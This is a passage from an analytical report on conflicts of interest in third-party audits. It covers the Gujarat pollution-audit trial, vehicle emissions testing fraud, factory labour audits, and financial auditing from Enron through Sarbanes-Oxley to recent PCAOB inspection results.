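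The trial is also a limited test of the theory that auditors are biased without knowing it. If auditors could not help favouring clients, changing the rules should have made little difference, yet most of the false reporting in Gujarat stopped. In the laboratory experiments of Moore and colleagues, by contrast, the type of pay had no significant effect on bias. But auditors who invent readings presumably know they are doing so, which makes the trial weak evidence about unconscious bias in judgments based on ambiguous evidence.

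### Emissions and costs

In the final survey, plants under the new rules polluted on average 0.211 standard deviations less than plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, gives the reduction as 28 per cent, but that figure does not appear in the journal article.

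A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.114 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, and many of them probably remained above the limit. The likely reason is that the board punished the dirtiest plants much more severely, so accurate audits gave other plants very little reason to change. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 per cent of the board's responses were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution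 was above ten times the limit.

The new audits cost 45,000 rupees each, nearly twice the 24,000 that plants paid under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the total extra cost, including back-checks and pollution-control equipment, was about $1,300 per plant, and that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive". The cost estimate leaves out the running costs of pollution control, and the value they place on cleaner air and water may not suit local conditions.

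### What the package cannot separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks together because the sample was too small to test each one alone, so the trial does not estimate their separate effects. In terms of the repeat-business model, random assignment removed the auditor's fear of losing the client, and back-checks made a false report more likely to be caught.

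The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by 0.257 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the researchers had just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, and this feedback alone could have changed their behaviour. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

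The higher fee alone probably did little. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the fee rose by only 21,000. Without checks, most auditors would have earned more by keeping the extra money and continuing to invent readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If nobody checks the audits, an assigned auditor can still take money from the plant. And if the fee is too low to pay for sampling, an assigned auditor has reason to skip it. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test it, so a regulator that can make only one of the changes cannot tell from the Gujarat results which to choose.

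### Audits that depend on judgment

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, though they believe every market for third-party audits has the same basic conflict of interest. They expect details to differ. In financial auditing, for instance, an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments may have to last longer than a year.

A greater difficulty in applying the trial's findings to safety audits is that pollution readings are unusually easy to back-check. Two engineers can sample the same chimney within days of each other, and they agree on what counts as a correct reading. In many safety audits, the auditor must instead judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and two honest experts may disagree.

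Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest auditor disagrees with the checker in 20 per cent of cases and a lenient one in 35 per cent. A team that audits 15 companies a year and has a fifth of its work checked is checked three times a year. Over that year, an honest team has about a 49 per cent chance of at least one disagreement (1 − 0.8³), and a lenient team has about a 27 per cent chance of none (0.65³), so telling them apart would take years of checks. In Gujarat, each plant provided readings for about seven pollutants, which made differences between auditors easier to see.

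Where there is no agreed measurement, paying auditors for accuracy would reward them for predicting the checker's opinion, even when the checker was wrong.

Random assignment and central payment remove the client's power over the auditor's income in any kind of audit, including those without a measurable answer, provided that the auditors on the approved list are competent to do one another's work. It is reasonable to expect this to reduce leniency in audits based on judgment, but the Gujarat trial is only indirect evidence because it always combined random assignment with back-checks. The effect would probably also be smaller where auditors already do most of the work they are paid for.

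Even for pollution, the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations, so more accurate audits may not reduce emissions where the regulator ignores reports of violations.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, before the paper appeared in print. They needed the High Court's consent because the court had created the audit scheme, and it consented only in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor at random, so neither the board's officials nor the auditors can influence the choice. The plant still pays for the audit, but the fee is fixed.

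J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required double-checking of auditors' work. But in 2019, 3ie found that officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating the measurements at the plants. No official explained why. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018.

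Gujarat kept the parts of the package that stop plants from choosing their auditors and dropped the part that reveals whether the auditor measured anything. The trial did not test this combination. Because the software covers the whole state, no plants remain under the old rules for comparison.

The best later evidence comes from a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). Its chapter *Other important issues* reviews audit reports on 26 large industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Auditors' readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors in the chimneys. Only six of the reports calculated the total pollution a unit released, and five of those totals were wrong because the auditors had not converted units of measurement. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and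 the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that these failures defeated the purpose of the scheme. Its review shows that random assignment had not produced careful audits. But CAG did not say how large the mismatches were or whether auditors had understated pollution, so the review does not establish that false reporting returned to its old level.

The researchers later worked with the board on a market in particulate emissions in Surat. The market relies on continuous monitors that send live readings from the chimneys. J-PAL reports that in a randomised trial, plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with plants under ordinary regulation.

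Other states were slower to copy the audit reform. In 2017, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board issued an order exempting a class of moderately polluting plants from routine inspection if they filed a yearly audit by an auditor the board chose at random. But according to 3ie, neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied Gujarat's scheme, had put any change into effect by 2019.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among the auditors' tasks. The rules do not explain how to reconcile the two. If companies can hire auditors directly for audits that regulators rely on, the conflict of interest found in Gujarat could return. The rules bar auditors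 from having other financial ties to the company but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict created by payment itself.

Nearly half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025, which helps to explain the interest in private auditors but may make their work hard to check. In January 2026 the environment ministry allowed registered private auditors to visit plants and verify compliance, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden*. It also made operating permits valid until a regulator cancels them, instead of requiring plants to renew them every five to 15 years. Regulators will therefore depend more on inspections and audits to discover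 violations.

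## Vehicle emissions stations and factory auditors: what inspection records show

Few regulators can rerun a sample of audits as the Gujarat researchers did, but many record every inspection, and economists have searched these records for signs of leniency. The largest collections come from car emissions tests. The federal Environmental Protection Agency requires many American states to run these tests, and most of those states license private garages to do the work. Drivers choose a licensed garage and pay it. They gain almost nothing from an accurate result, since a pass meets a legal requirement and a fail means paying for repairs.

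Most garages also sell repairs, so they have a reason to fail cars as well as a reason to pass them, and inspection records show which is stronger.

### Smog checks in California

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, studied individual tests in California, where drivers needed a certificate every two years and whenever a car changed hands. Inspectors measured the exhaust and checked the emission controls under the bonnet. They could help a car pass by warming up the engine first or judging the condition of the parts generously. Hubbard compared these tests with about 2,500 roadside inspections a year, in which state officials tested cars chosen at random and the result had no consequences for the driver. Similar cars failed much less often at private garages, and Hubbard estimated that inspectors' help cut the failure rate from about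 40 per cent to about 20 per cent.

The gap disappeared for recent models tested at new-car dealers, where the manufacturer's warranty covered emissions repairs and the driver lost little if the car failed. This could mean that inspectors were doing their customers a favour, or that owners who expect to pay for repairs have their cars tuned before the test. Tuning is a less convincing explanation for the differences between garages. Chain stores such as Sears failed cars much more often than independent garages did, and garages with many inspectors failed more than those with few. Hubbard attributes this to inspectors in large shops gaining little personally when a satisfied customer comes back.

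In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) measured how much repeat business a garage loses when it fails a car. A 2001 draft of the study describes 7,519 cars tested in late 1992 at 29 neighbouring garages in Fresno. Hubbard used vehicle identification numbers to find the 1990 results for about a third of them. Among cars tested at one of the 29 garages in both years, 72 per cent of those that had passed in 1990 returned to the same garage, compared with 56 per cent of those that had failed. The gap was still about 16 points after adjusting for prices and types of garage. This is the renewal gap of the repeat-business model, about a third of the 45 points in the invented example. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the data leave out drivers who went to a garage outside the group in 1992.

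Newcomers to the county were no more likely to fail than other drivers. This is evidence against the possibility that drivers who move house often also own dirtier cars, which would make drivers who fail less likely to return to a garage even if no one meant to punish it. Drivers who left a garage after a fail also chose similar garages to those who left after a pass. They might have chosen differently if the fail had mainly taught them something about their car.

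Garages that failed more cars also lost business from drivers they had never failed, although regulators kept failure rates secret. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in test revenue and $47 in profit. Drivers may have heard about strict garages from friends, or noticed other features common among them. Here a reputation for leniency attracts business, because the drivers who choose the garage want to pass, whereas DeAngelo expected reputation to keep auditors honest.

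### Inspectors who change employer

Leniency could come from the inspector or from the garage. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, separated the two by following inspectors who worked at more than one garage. Their data covered over three million tests from 2003 and 2004 in a large northern state. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 worked for several employers and carried out about 868,000 tests.

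The first step was to measure each garage's leniency using only tests by inspectors who worked nowhere else, after adjusting for each car's age, model and mileage. Leniency differed between garages by more than random assignment of cars would produce. The second step was to compare the results of inspectors who changed garages at each place they worked. When inspectors moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, their own pass rate rose by about 1.8 points. The change appeared within the first month, which points to instructions or incentives at the new garage rather than a slow change of values.

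The effect was more than three times as large at garages that did over 1,000 tests in the two years, but much weaker for inspectors who did over 1,000 tests themselves. Most of an inspector's pass rate did not change with the employer, so a regulator that disciplines only garages or only individual inspectors would miss part of the problem.

Inspectors chose when and where to move, so this was not an experiment. A lenient inspector might have looked for a lenient garage just as his own habits were changing, or he might have influenced his new colleagues. Pierce and Snyder accept that they cannot rule this out. The larger effect at big garages is some evidence against the second possibility, because one newcomer has less influence there.

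A later study by Pierce and Snyder, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, examined what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits put at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed.

### More competitors, more passes

New York fixes the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the research. Garages therefore have to compete for customers on something other than price. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) asked whether garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They used all 28 million computerised tests at 11,423 stations in the state from 2007 to 2010.

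Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return the next year. On average 42 per cent of cars returned, so the difference was only about 4.6 percentage points. But the garage also stood to lose repair work. Servicing and repairing one popular model cost its owner about $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross profit for the garage. If returning drivers brought the garage all of that work, failing a car would cost it about $50 in expected gross profit, nearly twice the higher test fee. Like non-audit services in accounting, repairs make a client worth far more than the price of the audit.

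Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each station. They adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. The pass rate averaged 93 per cent, and one more competitor raised it by 0.089 percentage points. The first competitor had perhaps three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising as more competitors were added, up to about the sixth.

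Dense areas might have cleaner cars, so it matters where the effect appears. The table gives the change in the pass rate for each additional competitor, with some figures calculated from the regression estimates.

| Tests | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
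| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | not significantly different from 0 |

The split by model year is the most persuasive evidence. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. The rules let cars from 1996 to 2000 pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with one, so the trick is easier on the older group. Competition raised pass rates only for that group. Cleaner cars in dense areas would not readily explain why the effect is limited to those model years.

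New stations responded most strongly to competition. They had few regular customers, and 40 per cent closed within a year. Owners of luxury cars were less inclined to shop around, so stations had less reason to please them.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. As expected, pass rates there did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, which is far larger than the main effect and in the opposite direction. Competition cannot explain this fall, though fleet vehicles in dense areas may be in worse condition, and the result suggests that neighbourhoods can differ in ways the controls miss. Bennett and colleagues say their results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

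Bennett and colleagues calculate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a neighbour within 0.2 miles, which is only about 2 per cent of the fails recorded. This figure probably understates the effect of competition, because drivers will travel further than two blocks for a pass, and a few very dirty cars produce much of the pollution. But earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. If these estimates are right, removing nearby competitors would leave most of that leniency in place, because a garage with no close neighbour still wants repeat business.

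State checks did not prevent it either. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

More competition usually gives customers more of what they want, which means weaker tests when they want a pass. Fixing the price removes a legitimate way to compete, so a regulator that adopts the Gujarat package's fixed audit fees but still lets companies choose their auditors could encourage competition on leniency. Bennett and colleagues suggest concentrating enforcement where competition is strongest, or accepting local monopolies. They also cite research which found that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The same concern applies to proposals for competing AI verifiers.

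### Detecting substituted tests in Mexico City

Undercover cars are expensive and garages may recognise them, but Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a way to detect cheating from the test records alone. Mexico City required tests twice a year, and in 2003 its central Federal District had 80 licensed centres, almost all private. To prevent cheating, cameras filmed the centres, inspectors arrived unannounced, and a computer read the emissions straight from the exhaust so that technicians could not type in false readings.

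The technician did type in the details of the car, however. In return for a bribe, he could test a clean "donor" car and file the result under the number plate of a dirty one. This leaves a trace, because the same car supplies two or more results in a row. In a 2012 working paper, Oliva shows sequences in which cars of different ages and engine sizes have almost identical readings for several gases. To test for this at each centre, she estimated an equation of this form:

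reading = a × previous reading in the same lane + effect of the car's own features + error

At an honest centre, a should be zero, because one car's exhaust does not affect the next car's. Similar cars might arrive together, for instance from one company, so Oliva also controlled for readings taken in neighbouring lanes at about the same time. She found significant evidence of substitution at 63 of the 80 centres. At the 5 per cent level she used, chance alone would flag about four. A second method, which shuffled the order of the tests to see how often such close matches occur by chance, flagged 75. The resemblance was also stronger between tests less than five minutes apart, as expected if the same car stayed in place for both tests.

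Because the method identifies centres but not individual drivers, Oliva estimated how many drivers cheated by using the least suspicious centres to work out how often each type of car would pass a fair test, then looking for excess passes elsewhere. By this estimate, at least 9.6 per cent of owners of older cars paid a bribe, which averaged about $20. The figure is a minimum because cheats probably avoid honest centres, so the cars tested there are cleaner than average. This makes the estimated fair pass rate too high and the excess elsewhere too small. In 2002, journalists took a dirty car to seven centres and bought a certificate at six.

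Drivers could also get a dirty car through the test without bribing anyone, by retesting it until it passed. Emissions vary from one test to the next, retests were unlimited, and every second one was free. Oliva cites research in Phoenix that found that 32 per cent of cars that failed once and then passed would have failed again if retested immediately. A company that can shop among honest auditors could benefit in the same way if their results vary.

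Stricter testing might not have been worth its cost. In Oliva's simulation, ending the cheating and charging more for retests prevented 1,443 tons of pollution. She valued the resulting fall in deaths at $1.5 million, but the changes cost car owners $3.7 million. The benefit estimate is rough and leaves out illness, among other things.

The cheating continued for many years after her data ended. In June 2016, three months after Mexico City's first air quality alert in 13 years, the environment ministry announced new rules against corruption at the test centres, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

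### Labour auditors in supplier factories

Companies that sell clothes, toys or electronics often buy them from factories they do not own. Many have a code of conduct for these suppliers, covering issues such as wages, working hours, safety and child labour, and rely on private auditors to check that factories follow it. A factory can lose orders if the audit goes badly. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does, so researchers can compare audits by who paid. Car tests do not allow this comparison because the driver always pays.

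*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

The result on payment is what the repeat-business model predicts. The result on training has nothing to do with incentives, since a poorly trained auditor can miss a locked fire exit or a forged timesheet whoever pays, so central assignment would not correct it. The result on earlier visits suggests changing the individual auditors as well as the firm, although a new auditor has to learn how the factory works. That result also differs from the laboratory experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which closer contact with a client did not significantly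 affect bias.

None of these comparisons includes a back-check, so they can't show whether the auditors who reported more violations were more accurate. A returning auditor, for example, may report fewer violations because the factory has fixed the ones found last time.

Factories that pay for their own audits may also differ from those whose buyers pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risky factories have ten violations each and safe ones four, and that every auditor reports all of them. If 70 per cent of the factories with buyer-paid audits are risky, compared with 30 per cent of those that pay for their own, the first group averages 8.2 reported violations and the second 5.8. This gap could be mistaken for leniency by the auditors whom factories pay. Buyers could produce it by paying for audits mainly where they expect trouble. Statistical controls for country, industry or size remove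 only the differences that appear in the records.

The records can also understate the effect of payment if the worst factories prefer to hire their own auditors, just as owners of dirty cars in Mexico City probably sought out corrupt centres. A buyer could measure this effect by randomly choosing which factories pay for their own audits and sending a second team to a sample of both groups.

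## Financial statement audits before and after Enron

Companies hired outside accountants to check their books long before any law required it. The strictest American rules on these auditors' independence date from 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed with it.

### What a financial audit certifies

A financial audit ends in an opinion on whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and reviews the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. The auditor has to follow auditing standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted in its guide to the Enron affair. The opinion does not guarantee that there is no fraud or that the business is well run. But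 if the auditor seriously doubts that the company will survive the next year, it has to report this in a going-concern opinion.

Shareholders need the audit, but they are usually too numerous and scattered to hire an auditor, so the company hires one for them with their money. Congress kept this arrangement when it made audits compulsory after the stock market crash of 1929. At a 1933 hearing, the accountant Arthur Carter urged senators to entrust the work to his profession. *Accounting's Big Lie*, a critique by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recounts that Carter answered "our conscience" when a senator asked him who audited the auditors.

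### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. It had kept debts and losses off its books through partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms in the world, had approved the accounts.

Andersen earned $25 million a year from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, and it expected the total to reach about $100 million, according to Robert Prentice, a business professor quoted by Project On Government Oversight. Some of the other work concerned the partnerships. An inquiry commissioned by Enron's board linked $5.7 million of Andersen's fees to them and concluded that the firm had failed in its professional duties, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). An Andersen partner dismissed the inquiry as a "self-review"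 meant to protect Enron's directors. His objection to who commissioned it was fair, but it also applies to any audit that a company buys.

Enron was a very large client but a small part of Andersen's business. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001, so Enron provided roughly 0.6 per cent of it, and even fees of $100 million would have been little more than 1 per cent. In the repeat-business example, a client could safely provide almost 6 per cent of an auditor's business, so a limit on revenue from one client would not have excluded Enron. By the reputation theory, Andersen could lose far more business from its other clients than it could gain from Enron. But the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended on the Enron account.

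Andersen had given in to Enron before. While auditing the 1997 accounts, it found $51 million of errors, and correcting them would have cut Enron's profit for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make the corrections, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway.

Andersen also had technical experts whom partners could consult on difficult accounting questions, but its rules let each partner make the final decision. Demetrios Logothetis, the current chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), said that these experts told the partner on the Enron account what the accounting should be, and he ignored them (quoted in Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). In 2001, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, one of the experts who had objected, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

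Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as federal scrutiny increased. Prosecutors indicted the firm itself in March 2002, many clients left, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm remained.

Closure is about the heaviest penalty an audit firm can suffer, and the prospect of it did not keep Andersen honest. Governments may also be unable to use this penalty again, because only four large firms are left and closing another would leave many multinational companies with very little choice of auditor.

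### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second accounting scandal, this one at the telecommunications company WorldCom. Under the Act, companies could still hire their own auditors, but with new restrictions on the relationship. Legislators have since copied some of these restrictions into AI laws.

The first restriction is on the non-audit services that an audit firm can sell to a company it audits. The firm may no longer keep the client's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other things. It can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. The restriction makes each client worth less to the firm and removes the most convenient way to reward a lenient auditor. It also stops auditors from reviewing their own work. The client still pays the audit fee, which at Enron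 was almost half of what the company paid its auditor.

The Act also gave the job of hiring, paying and supervising the auditor to the audit committee, a group of directors who are not managers and who take no consulting fees from the company. This matters because managers prepare the accounts and have the most to hide. But directors can have ties to managers. Ten of Enron's 15 most recent outside directors had conflicts of interest, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron’s Collapse*. Two had earned more than $6.5 million in consulting fees, which the Act now bars for committee members. Others had links to charities that Enron supported, which the Act does not clearly bar.

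Audit committees still depend on managers for information. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, and that informal talks with management about the auditor's quality and independence still played a meaningful part in their assessments. The chairs also used PCAOB inspection reports to compare audit firms.

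The partner rotation rule requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to leave the account after five years. Duncan's successor would have had less reason to defend Duncan's earlier decisions. But the audit firm stays, and the new partner's colleagues expect him to keep the client.

Under the cooling-off rule, an audit firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. Edward Ketz, an accounting professor quoted by Project On Government Oversight, argues that companies hire only the auditors who "played ball" and that one year is too short. A one-year delay makes such a job only slightly less attractive.

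Finally, the Act created the PCAOB, which registers the audit firms of listed companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Before then, the profession had written its own standards and audit firms had reviewed one another. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers. The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). No company can withhold its share to punish an inspector, but each company still pays its own auditor.

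| Remedy | Which of the seven questions it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on non-audit services | None directly, but payment for other work shrinks | The company still selects, pays and dismisses the auditor |
| Selection by the audit committee | Who selects, who dismisses and who inside the company receives the auditor's findings | The company still pays, and its own directors choose |
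| Partner rotation | None, since only the individual changes | The audit firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| Cooling-off period | None, but it delays one kind of personal reward | The firm's own interest in the client |
| PCAOB | Who writes the auditing standards, who approves auditors and who checks their work, plus a regulator's power to remove them | The company still selects and pays |

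### Compulsory changes of audit firm

The European Union went further in a regulation that took effect in 2016. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firms after ten years and wait four years before returning to the old one. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The regulation also caps fees for permitted non-audit services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

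In the repeat-business example, an honest fail costs the auditor 112 if the relationship has no fixed end. With a ten-year limit, and ignoring any later return, it costs about 84 in the first year, 16 in the ninth and nothing in the tenth. A ten-year limit therefore does little to reduce the cost of an honest fail in the early years.

Italy required listed companies to change audit firms long before the EU did. Auditors there served three-year terms, renewable twice, so an auditor in its third term could not be renewed. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found more conservative accounts in the third term than in the first two, as the model predicts. But an auditor also knows the company better by then, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of incentives.

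Changing audit firms was expensive. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that newly appointed auditors in Italy worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16 per cent less, or about 28 per cent less per hour. They later charged more than normal, which is the low-balling pattern DeAngelo described. Departing auditors raised their fees by 7 per cent in their final year, and the quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change.

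The evidence on rotating partners is also divided. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually direct data from China on the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. Auditors demanded corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Perhaps partners work harder when they know a successor will soon read their files. In the United States, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data and found no evidence that quality declined during a partner's five years, and little sign that bringing in a new partner improved it.

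Europe's rules did not prevent the fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company that EY had audited for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in banks in the Philippines. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate after newspapers reported fraud, had already failed to verify the money that spring. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. In several earlier years EY had accepted documents from a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. A bank balance is as easy to recheck as a chimney emissions reading, and checking it requires no accounting judgment. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Germany also dropped the extensions to the ten-year limit on how long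 a firm can audit the same company.

### Whether consulting fees make auditors lenient

Researchers often use going-concern opinions to test auditors' independence. Clients dislike these opinions because they can frighten lenders and customers, and outsiders can see whether the auditor gave one. If consulting fees make auditors more lenient, struggling companies that pay their auditors more for consulting should receive fewer going-concern opinions.

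In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied 1,158 financially distressed American companies, 96 of which received a going-concern opinion for the first time. The chance of receiving one was not significantly related to non-audit fees. The researchers suggested that auditors' concern for their reputation and fear of lawsuits outweighed the fees. With only 96 such opinions, the study could have missed a modest effect.

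British data gave a different result. *Audit Fees, Non-Audit Fees and Auditor Going-Concern Reporting Decisions in the United Kingdom* (Basioudis, Papakonstantinou and Geiger, 2008) found that distressed companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to receive a going-concern warning, while those with high audit fees were more likely to. Lawsuits against auditors are rarer in Britain, which may explain part of the difference.

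Studies of manipulated profits disagree as well. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) examined about 3,000 American companies in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that paid relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to only just meet analysts' forecasts, and made larger unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) replied in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* that the result for adjustments largely disappeared after they allowed for the companies' performance.

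These studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, and troubled companies may need more of it. They also estimate an average effect, which could be near zero even if auditors were seriously lenient towards a few exceptionally valuable clients, such as Enron. The case for restricting non-audit services therefore rests more on the incentive they create than on a measured effect.

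### Inspections of the auditors

PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. They review parts of selected audits and publish a report on each firm. Part I.A of the report lists the audits with the most serious findings, where the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own policy group, counts one restatement among the 312 audits reviewed at the largest firms in 2025, but errors can take years to discover.

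The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but for years China and several European countries refused to allow this. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Companies selected and paid their auditors in both groups. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation.

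The countries that kept inspectors out also differ in their laws and business habits, so this comparison is less secure than the lottery in Gujarat. More warnings also need not mean more accurate warnings. DeFond and Lennox (2017) partly answer that objection in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* After inspectors criticised auditors' work on internal controls, those auditors gave adverse opinions on controls to more of the clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong.

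Inspections can also help auditors win business. In *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (2017), Aobdia and Shroff found that foreign auditors gained roughly 4 to 6 per cent in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them. In car testing, by contrast, stricter garages lost customers.

KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let its staff review those files beforehand. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC and admitted the facts, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Its auditors had also shared answers to internal training exams.

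Firms can do something similar without stealing anything. Ho reported that Logothetis, who spent 40 years at EY, told investors that firms work out which risky clients the PCAOB is likely to pick and "send an army of people" to review those files. This may improve the audits that matter most, but it also means that inspection results probably make the firms' other audits look better than they are.

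### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The latest inspection results are the best in years. Inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in 23 per cent, down from 38 per cent in 2024 (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The rate was 58 per cent for foreign firms outside the global networks. The next table gives the rates for the six largest American firms (Ho and Flook 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

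| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

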